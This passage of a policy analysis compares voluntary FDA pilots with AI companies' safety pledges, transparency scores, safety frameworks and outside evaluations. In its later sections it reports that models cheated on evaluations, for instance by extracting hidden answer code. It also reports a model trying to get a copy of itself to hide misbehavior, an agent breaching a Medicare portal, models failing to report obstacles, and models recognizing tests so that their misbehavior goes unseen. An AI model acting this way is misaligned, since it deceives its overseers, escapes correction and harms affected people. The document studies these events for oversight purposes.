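The participation numbers are a poor measure of demand because the FDA also limited places. *An Open Letter in Response to the FDA's Public Comment Request* (Flemyng, 2019) notes that the Clinical Data Summary pilot had room for at most nine drug applications. Groups of just under ten are common, which suggests that the paperwork law may have limited other pilots too, though the FDA gives that reason only for Pre-Cert.

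The refusals are more informative, and publicity most clearly separates what companies refused from what they accepted. Companies let the FDA or its contractors examine their software teams and factories when the public could not link the findings to them by name. When the FDA asked them to publish trial reports under their own names, nearly all refused. Only one program tested the effect of publicity directly, and unlike the others it offered no reward, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

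Even a pilot that offers companies a clear benefit can fail to attract them. In January 2026 the FDA reported "minimal industry interest" in STAR, a pilot that reviews parts of a drug application early to speed up the decision (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA reports lack of interest, high rejection rate for its STAR program*). The agency also rejected many of the few companies that applied. In a survey covered by RAPS, a society for regulatory affairs professionals, only five of 13 drug companies had joined any of the pilots listed, and four of those five had joined more than one. Much of what the FDA learns about the industry may therefore come from the same few companies.

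Voluntary pilots don't always attract the best companies. A pilot that offers recognition attracts companies that expect to do well, while one that offers relief from a requirement attracts companies for which the requirement is expensive. Some of these have good products but little money for trials, and others have weak evidence and would struggle in an ordinary review. The FDA screens TEMPO applicants for risk and for a reasonable expectation of benefit, but participants will still differ from manufacturers that chose the normal route, so comparing the two groups' results would not show the effect of the relief itself.

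Program records are most reliable on plain facts, such as how many companies joined, and on failures the agency did not want to admit. The FDA's statement that the first Pre-Cert appraisals were not specific enough to support decisions is convincing because the agency was admitting its own mistake. Its conclusion that it needed new powers deserves more caution because, although the legal obstacles were real, blaming the law also strengthened the FDA's case for more authority. Thompson thought the FDA could already do a good deal under existing law, such as approving in advance how a developer may update a product.

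The records can't show whether the nine companies that volunteered for Pre-Cert were candid. Much of what they supplied was confidential business information that the FDA may not disclose, so the agency's report describes their practices only in general terms. An outside evaluator bound by the same confidentiality rules could have compared what each company told the FDA with the company's own internal logs, and published how often the two matched without naming any company.

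## AI companies' public record scored against their pledges

The FDA collected data from the companies in its pilots, but nobody collected data from AI companies under the pledges they made to the White House in 2023. Researchers checking whether the companies kept those pledges have to rely on what the companies chose to publish. They break each pledge into yes-or-no questions called indicators, search a company's public documents for evidence, and award a point for each yes. The total measures what a company has disclosed, which may differ from what it has done.

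### How one promise becomes a point

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores, and counted only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024.

In one commitment, the companies "commit generally" to several good causes, including protecting children. Wang and colleagues turned this into the question of whether a company takes steps to protect children. They read each company's main documents and asked an AI search tool what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit. Two of the researchers separately scored every company, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

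Meta got the point because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two American organizations that fight child abuse. Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something else that worked against it. A stricter scorer could have refused the point, and the pledge is too vague to determine who would be right. A large company would find it hard to break such a promise, and Wang and colleagues themselves question whether promises like this are meaningful.

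Promises that sound more concrete have the same problem. The companies agreed to reward outsiders for finding flaws in their systems, usually through a "bug bounty" program. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that a program could exclude many problems with AI models and arguably still comply. The programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

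Vague wording also makes scores depend on the scorer. The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Two people awarding points at random, at the study's average rate, would have agreed about half the time. Some scores changed between drafts, although the cutoff date for evidence stayed the same. Wang and colleagues give Microsoft 83% in a preprint and 73% in the published version. A difference of a few points between two companies therefore means little.

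The search probably favors the companies. It looks for evidence that a company kept a promise and leaves out press reports and leaks that might show the opposite. It also goes back to January 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so a company can earn points for something it was already doing. Wang and colleagues had no earlier scores and no comparison group, so they can't say whether the pledges changed anything.

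### What the White House scores show

OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The average was 54%.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. Reporting limitations is a better sign of candor, and even OpenAI got no point for that. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their adversarial testing covered every risk named in the commitment.

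The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but that is impossible with 11 companies at zero and none with full marks.) Security is a fair reason to disclose little, but each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have published something without much risk.

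The high scores can be just as misleading. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. Only eight companies do. If a company scored 11 out of 30, or 37%, and four of those points were for labeling sound and images it doesn't produce, leaving out those four questions would lower its score to 7 out of 26, or 27%.

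Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. Companies that signed in the first round also scored higher than those that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signers' practices fit the commitments better. But the seven early signers were the Forum's six members and Inflection, which scored 37%. The study therefore can't separate the effect of signing early from that of being a large, prominent developer with many published documents. Most Forum members also got a point for membership itself, because it counted as a way to share information about risks.

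### What the companies replied

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, asked signatories what they had done about each numbered commitment. Amazon (2025) answered with a general statement, describing "extensive in-house testing" and work with other companies on chemical, biological and nuclear risks but giving no results. Google went through the commitments one by one. Under the promise to share information about risks, it listed signing another set of voluntary commitments.

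Inflection's own account of its work on two pledges was nearly the reverse of the scores Wang and colleagues had given it. It had received zero for protecting its model weights, but it wrote that it encrypts them and lets only authorized staff with extra background checks handle them. It also wrote that it had no formal watermarking system yet, though it had received full marks for labeling AI-generated content, presumably because it had no audio or image models to label. The reply came two weeks after the study's cutoff, and nobody appears to have checked it, but it shows why a zero shouldn't be read as proof that a company did nothing.

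Some disagreements were about what a commitment meant. Meta claimed it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave it points for public reporting, but they read the information-sharing commitment as requiring something more. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program but got no point because it hadn't specified that the program covered its AI systems. When Transformer asked Meta why it didn't seem to test whether its models could copy themselves, a capability the commitments mention, a spokesperson said Meta tests for autonomous hacking skills, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

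These replies would have been more useful before the scores were final. A scorer could send each company the items on which it scored zero and ask whether it took no action, took action but published nothing, or considers the question irrelevant. The answers would still be self-reported, but they would distinguish these cases, which all count as zero.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

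The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses the same kind of scoring but doesn't depend on pledges. It has 100 indicators of what developers disclose about their main model, from the sources of its training data to how many people use it. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both this index and the White House study, so the two are not independent. The index has the advantage of having been repeated, with three editions so far. The figures below come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

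| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 |
| Indicators | Original set | Original set | Revised set |

The rise in 2024 came largely from a change in how the researchers collected information. In 2023 they searched for it themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to fill in a report, which could include facts the companies had never published. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several gave the computing power they had used for training, and several explained how they enforce their rules for users. Others clarified that they hadn't hired people to create training data, which took little effort to disclose.

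So scoring can lead companies to disclose real information, but they also learn which questions count, as happened with European banks and the ECB's list of climate disclosures. The 2025 edition suggests that the effect may not last. After the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder, only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to file a report, down from 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral had both filed in 2024 but did not in 2025, so the researchers compiled their reports.

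The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates how much disclosure declined. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored between 14 and 32, and without them the 2025 average would be about 49. The harder questions explain some of the remaining drop, but companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but none of these for its 2025 model. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's, Anthropic's and Google's fell by six or less.

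Companies may be sharing some of the missing information privately. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) says that developers increasingly do this, and that voluntary commitments and new laws encourage it. A company could therefore tell governments more while its public score falls. That would help a supervisor, but outsiders could not check what the company had told it.

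IBM scored 95 in 2025, so nearly complete disclosure is possible for at least one company. It had scored only 53% against the White House commitments. The index covered five of the six Forum members that had led the White House study (all but Microsoft), and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. The three most open companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy, which would make them the kind of skeptical audience that the theory of unravelling requires. Smaller developers may also have less to lose by revealing how they built a model.

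A high score still depends partly on effort, since companies that wrote their own reports and discussed them at length with the researchers scored considerably higher. A point for an evaluation also shows only that the company published it, not that the result was accurate. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had seen it before.

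### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments obtained more specific promises, which 20 companies eventually signed. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each company agreed to assess the risks of its most advanced models, define in advance how much risk would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached that level. If it couldn't bring the risk back below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each company also agreed to publish a framework setting this out.

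Eight of the 20 signatories had published nothing by November 2025, including all three from China (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores aren't comparable with those for the White House pledges, because Schaffelder and colleagues assessed how good a company's plan was, while Wang and colleagues checked whether the company had done anything that fit its promise. Schaffelder and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculate that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies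 could improve a lot by borrowing from their competitors.

Many of the commitments were found to be too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do, or to tell later whether it had kept them. A framework is also only a plan, so a company could score well on a well-written one that it never follows.

The most recent grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. In July 2026, its panel of outside experts gave nine companies grades from B− to F for their safety frameworks, including two Fs. The best grade for sharing information was a B+.

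Companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments. The changes took several forms:

- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change and still protect its model better than the rival did.
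- Google DeepMind's 2025 framework presents its safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole industry, since one company's caution achieves little if others don't follow. In September 2025 the company also tightened the framework by adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.
- Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this as a promise to act alone, but it also committed itself to publishing regular risk reports.

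One argument for making a promise conditional on what rivals do is that the public may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken such a promise unless they know how dangerous the rival's model is and how well the rival protects it, and they rarely have that information.

When companies are scored against their own pledges, they can also raise their scores by deleting the pledges they are breaking. A company that makes ten promises and keeps seven scores 70%. If it drops the other three, its score rises to 100% although its behavior hasn't changed. Scorers can avoid this by keeping the original Seoul text as the standard, or by using outside criteria as Schaffelder and colleagues did. They should also save every version of a framework.

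Rankings can also hide a general decline, because a company can gain places simply when others do worse. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's index despite being one of the four companies that had weakened their commitments. In the same edition, xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

### The reports on the G7's Hiroshima code

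An authority can send every company the same questions so that researchers don't have to search through scattered documents. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima code, and asked the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor it. In February 2025 the OECD launched a form with 39 questions on matters such as testing, security and incident reporting, and it publishes the answers.

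According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 24 of them, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. The organizations ranged from developers of large models to telephone companies and consultancies, and three had fewer than ten employees. Even among the 17 organizations that helped design the form, fewer than half filed a report.

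The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one focused on a single model. A customer comparing two developers could easily find that one report described an ethics committee and the other a specific product.

The answers were also hard to verify. Companies described their testing programs but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most didn't separate what they already did from what they planned to do. This was partly because the form often asked whether an organization did something without asking how. For example, a company could truthfully answer that it has experts attack its models before release without saying whether they spent an afternoon or six months on it.

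Bogen and colleagues noticed that some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, relying instead on links to documents they had written for other purposes. Links save work, but if a company later changes the linked page, nobody can tell what it originally reported. Smaller organizations with fewer existing documents tended to answer the questions directly, though a few treated the form partly as advertising.

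The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes that participants in the exercise reported several internal benefits. Bogen and colleagues found that filling in the form could help a company find gaps and clarify who was responsible for what. These benefits don't depend on outside readers believing the report. However, when researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested scoring or ranking the reports, the participants they consulted objected.

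In May 2026 the OECD (2026) released a simpler second version, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI. This should make reports easier to compare. More than 50 organizations had promised to file, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, a preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro. The OECD describes the reports as providing "comparable information", but none of the changes it announced involves checking the answers. Bogen and colleagues had recommended that each report state which parts an independent auditor had reviewed, who the auditor was and what it found.

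## AI companies' own test reports compared with outside checks

Pledge scores and questionnaire answers depend on what a company chooses to publish. In some cases since 2025, an outsider has repeated a company's test, read the private version of a public report or learned of an incident from a source other than the company. These cases aren't a random sample, because outsiders could mostly check only where a company gave them access or something went wrong in public. They show how a company's account can differ from an independent one, but not how often this happens.

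### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs it, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026 on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

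The two setups use different harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference using the previous model. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

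| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapted harness. Its lowest score was 34 points higher than the standard harness's best score, and its best run cost about $7,000 less than the standard harness's best run.

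Both figures are accurate. A customer who uses OpenAI's own software wants to know what the model can do with it, while someone comparing OpenAI's model with Google's needs the same conditions for both. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with that harness because it discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI reported that changing two settings tripled the model's scores. ARC Prize replied that its official scores excluded such settings to keep comparisons fair. It now reports and labels both results.

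Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. ARC Prize's own list gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but on the standard harness the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% figure to announce the arrival of artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize had published both scores that day, but if OpenAI had been the only tester, it could have left out the lower one.

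Outside testers must also make choices that can change the result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested this way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

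| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. A company could quote the last to impress customers or the first to reassure regulators, and either way it would be citing an independent evaluator.

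### Private tests and missing system cards

A company can also improve a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's choices between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4.

If 27 variants are equally good but chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will score about 20 points too high on average. As in Milgrom's model, readers could allow for this only if they knew about the other 26.

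Some system cards were late or missing in the same period. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. Even if a late card is complete and accurate, customers start using the model before they can read about its faults.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new one. The law doesn't improve developers' tests, and outside testers can still get very little time before a release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. It could see the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, on only two of those days.

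### The public and private versions of a risk report

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks of its models and lets METR read a fuller version. This allows an unusually direct comparison between what the company tells the public and what it tells an outsider in confidence.

The August 2026 report addressed the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"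 would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. But nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public version would probably have imagined a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. The wording left out the most important uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

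METR then made its own estimate, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that, on tasks with clear goals, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement was a combined benchmark score, which had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

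METR's figures measure how fast the models are improving, which is related to how much AI speeds up research but not the same. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The figures therefore can't prove that Anthropic's August estimate was wrong, though they make the confident public wording look less justified.

An earlier review was more critical of the argument itself. Anthropic's February 2026 report had concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, and METR wasn't saying that the risk was high. Anthropic had given METR the material for this unfavorable review, which a company interested only in appearances would be less likely to do.

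### Results that count against the company

System cards include bad results, some of them worse than the previous model's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI could have reported only the improvement. The admission isn't trivial, because customers will be annoyed to find that an agent didn't tell them a file was missing. OpenAI also described instructions that substantially reduce the problem in its coding product.

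OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the company gave up a product. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. ARC Prize's list for late September includes a related model, GPT-6.1 Sol, but not Astra.

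OpenAI shelved a model because of one bad result on an alignment test, so the test is clearly more than publicity. But outsiders don't know how many other bad results OpenAI judged acceptable.

Companies have also published results that favor a competitor. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 did better on alignment than Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic argued that no single team could explore all the useful ways to design such tests, which is a good reason for companies to test each other's models even when they trust their own staff.

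Incidents are harder to check than test scores because only the company may know that one has happened. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. METR had already credited OpenAI for sharing incidents during its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some were embarrassing, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported them, since the same monitoring might also catch something worse.

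The Australian Medicare case is less favorable to OpenAI. In June 2026, one of its agents breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

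Three months is a long time for a system's owner not to know about a breach, because the owner may need to close the hole, look for other intruders or warn patients. A frank public account in the fall doesn't help with any of that, so a company can publish many incidents and still fail the people most affected by one of them. Outsiders also can't tell whether the 19 published cases are most of OpenAI's incidents or only a few, because they have no full list to compare them with.

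In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic attributed two incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It acknowledged that it had described both faults in earlier system cards, so reporting them had not been enough to prevent their consequences. Anthropic planned to have METR review the incidents independently.

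### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI company, under agreed terms on what it may see and publish. Companies began offering this kind of access in the fall of 2026 because testing a finished model misses a good deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst failures could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

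The older arrangements also gave companies a lot of control. For METR's review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic supplied selected internal documents, written answers and interviews. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

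In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. The terms of these arrangements differ considerably.

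| | METR at Anthropic | Four organizations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff on site, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, records and employees, which vary by assessor |
| Who pays | METR took no payment for its 11-week assessment but used Anthropic's models free | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Veto | None over findings | Assessors publish their own reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
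| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence |
| Delay | No right to delay announced | OpenAI can request one |
| Scope | Safety practices, incidents, and the alignment of models and training | A separate, agreed set of questions for each assessor |

The first column draws partly on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For OpenAI, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the details of what each organization will do:

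- Apollo Research will spend four months on whether OpenAI's models try to subvert its controls, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
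- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, but he thinks that Goodfire's role sounds like contract work and that the whole program falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

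Critics are most concerned about assessors' ability to talk to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. This probably discourages the employees an assessor would most want to hear from. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

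Some of the terms protect the assessor's credibility even where access is narrow. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency".

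In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerns, so Anthropic can't benefit from doubt about whether it exists. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways.

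Whether METR deserves that trust is disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it doesn't, because it has too few staff, has social ties to people at the companies, and keeps its access only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that it has such ties and shares a research center with some AI company staff. But it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's money. Its two critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are also some evidence that Anthropic hasn't captured it.

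Gyges' objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner. In the laboratory audit experiment, evaluators became more lenient when firms could choose them, even though their fee stayed the same. METR's reputation depends on its willingness to criticize, which should discourage leniency, but a new evaluator hoping for its first contract might feel more pressure to be lenient. A public authority could reduce that pressure by choosing the evaluator or guaranteeing its access for a fixed term.

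Outside testers have already helped the companies themselves. For example, METR (2026) found several gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and the company has since fixed some of them.

### The dispute over what to measure

Access helps only if assessors and companies agree on what to look for. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

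Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The tester shows the model a passage, records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next, and calculates

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of those probabilities)

If a model gave the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

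Perplexity is an attractive yardstick because it is a single number, doesn't depend on a harness that gives the model tools or memory, and keeps improving after a model has solved every puzzle in a benchmark. The two companies have also published data. OpenAI had released perplexity figures for its models over time before it made the proposal, which Mowshowitz called an "excellent sign".

On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections: perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and a limit based on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

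The first and third objections are closely connected. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software without making it much better at predicting the next word of a novel. A company close to its perplexity limit could therefore stop improving text prediction and work on reinforcement learning instead, and its models would become more capable while their score on the official measure stayed the same. Reinforcement learning also worries safety researchers because it can teach a model to cheat to get rewards, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

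A company could easily game this measure because it would want its model to look worse than it is, whereas on ARC-AGI-3 companies want high scores. It could, for example, make the model spread its probabilities more evenly over possible next words. This would raise perplexity without changing the model's first choice of word or most of what it could do. An authority that adopted the measure would need to run the test itself, on text the company hadn't seen and with access to the model before any such adjustment. It would also have to divide the text into words or fragments in the same way for every model, since perplexities aren't otherwise comparable.

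Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit, but they don't provide a replacement. Perplexity could still be one of several measures. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature because the companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, whereas bank supervisors agree on what a loss is even when they dispute the right loss rate for a property loan.

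### Models that recognize a test

AI models may notice that they are being tested, a problem that bank stress tests don't have. Apollo found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier Google models, but Apollo had less confidence in this result because Argon also remarked much more often that it might be in a test. It once wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz, likewise reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

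Models' ability to recognize tests can distort comparisons between them. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of tasks they think are real and never in tasks they recognize as tests. The older model recognizes 20% of tests, so it misbehaves in 8% of all tests. The newer one recognizes 80%, so it misbehaves in only 2%. The system card would report a fourfold improvement, but customers would see no improvement. The developer need not have been dishonest, and an outside tester using the same tasks would get the same wrong answer.

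Agreement between a company's figures and an outsider's is therefore weaker evidence for AI models than it was for the Gujarat plants, where unannounced visits could catch what a scheduled audit missed. METR even wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. Taken too literally, this reasoning would make every result alarming. METR's solution is deeper access to a company's internal systems, and Apollo and METR will both examine records from training at OpenAI. Apollo will also look for subversion during the company's everyday use of its models, when a model is less likely to treat the situation as a test.

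## The US government's voluntary testing of AI models before release

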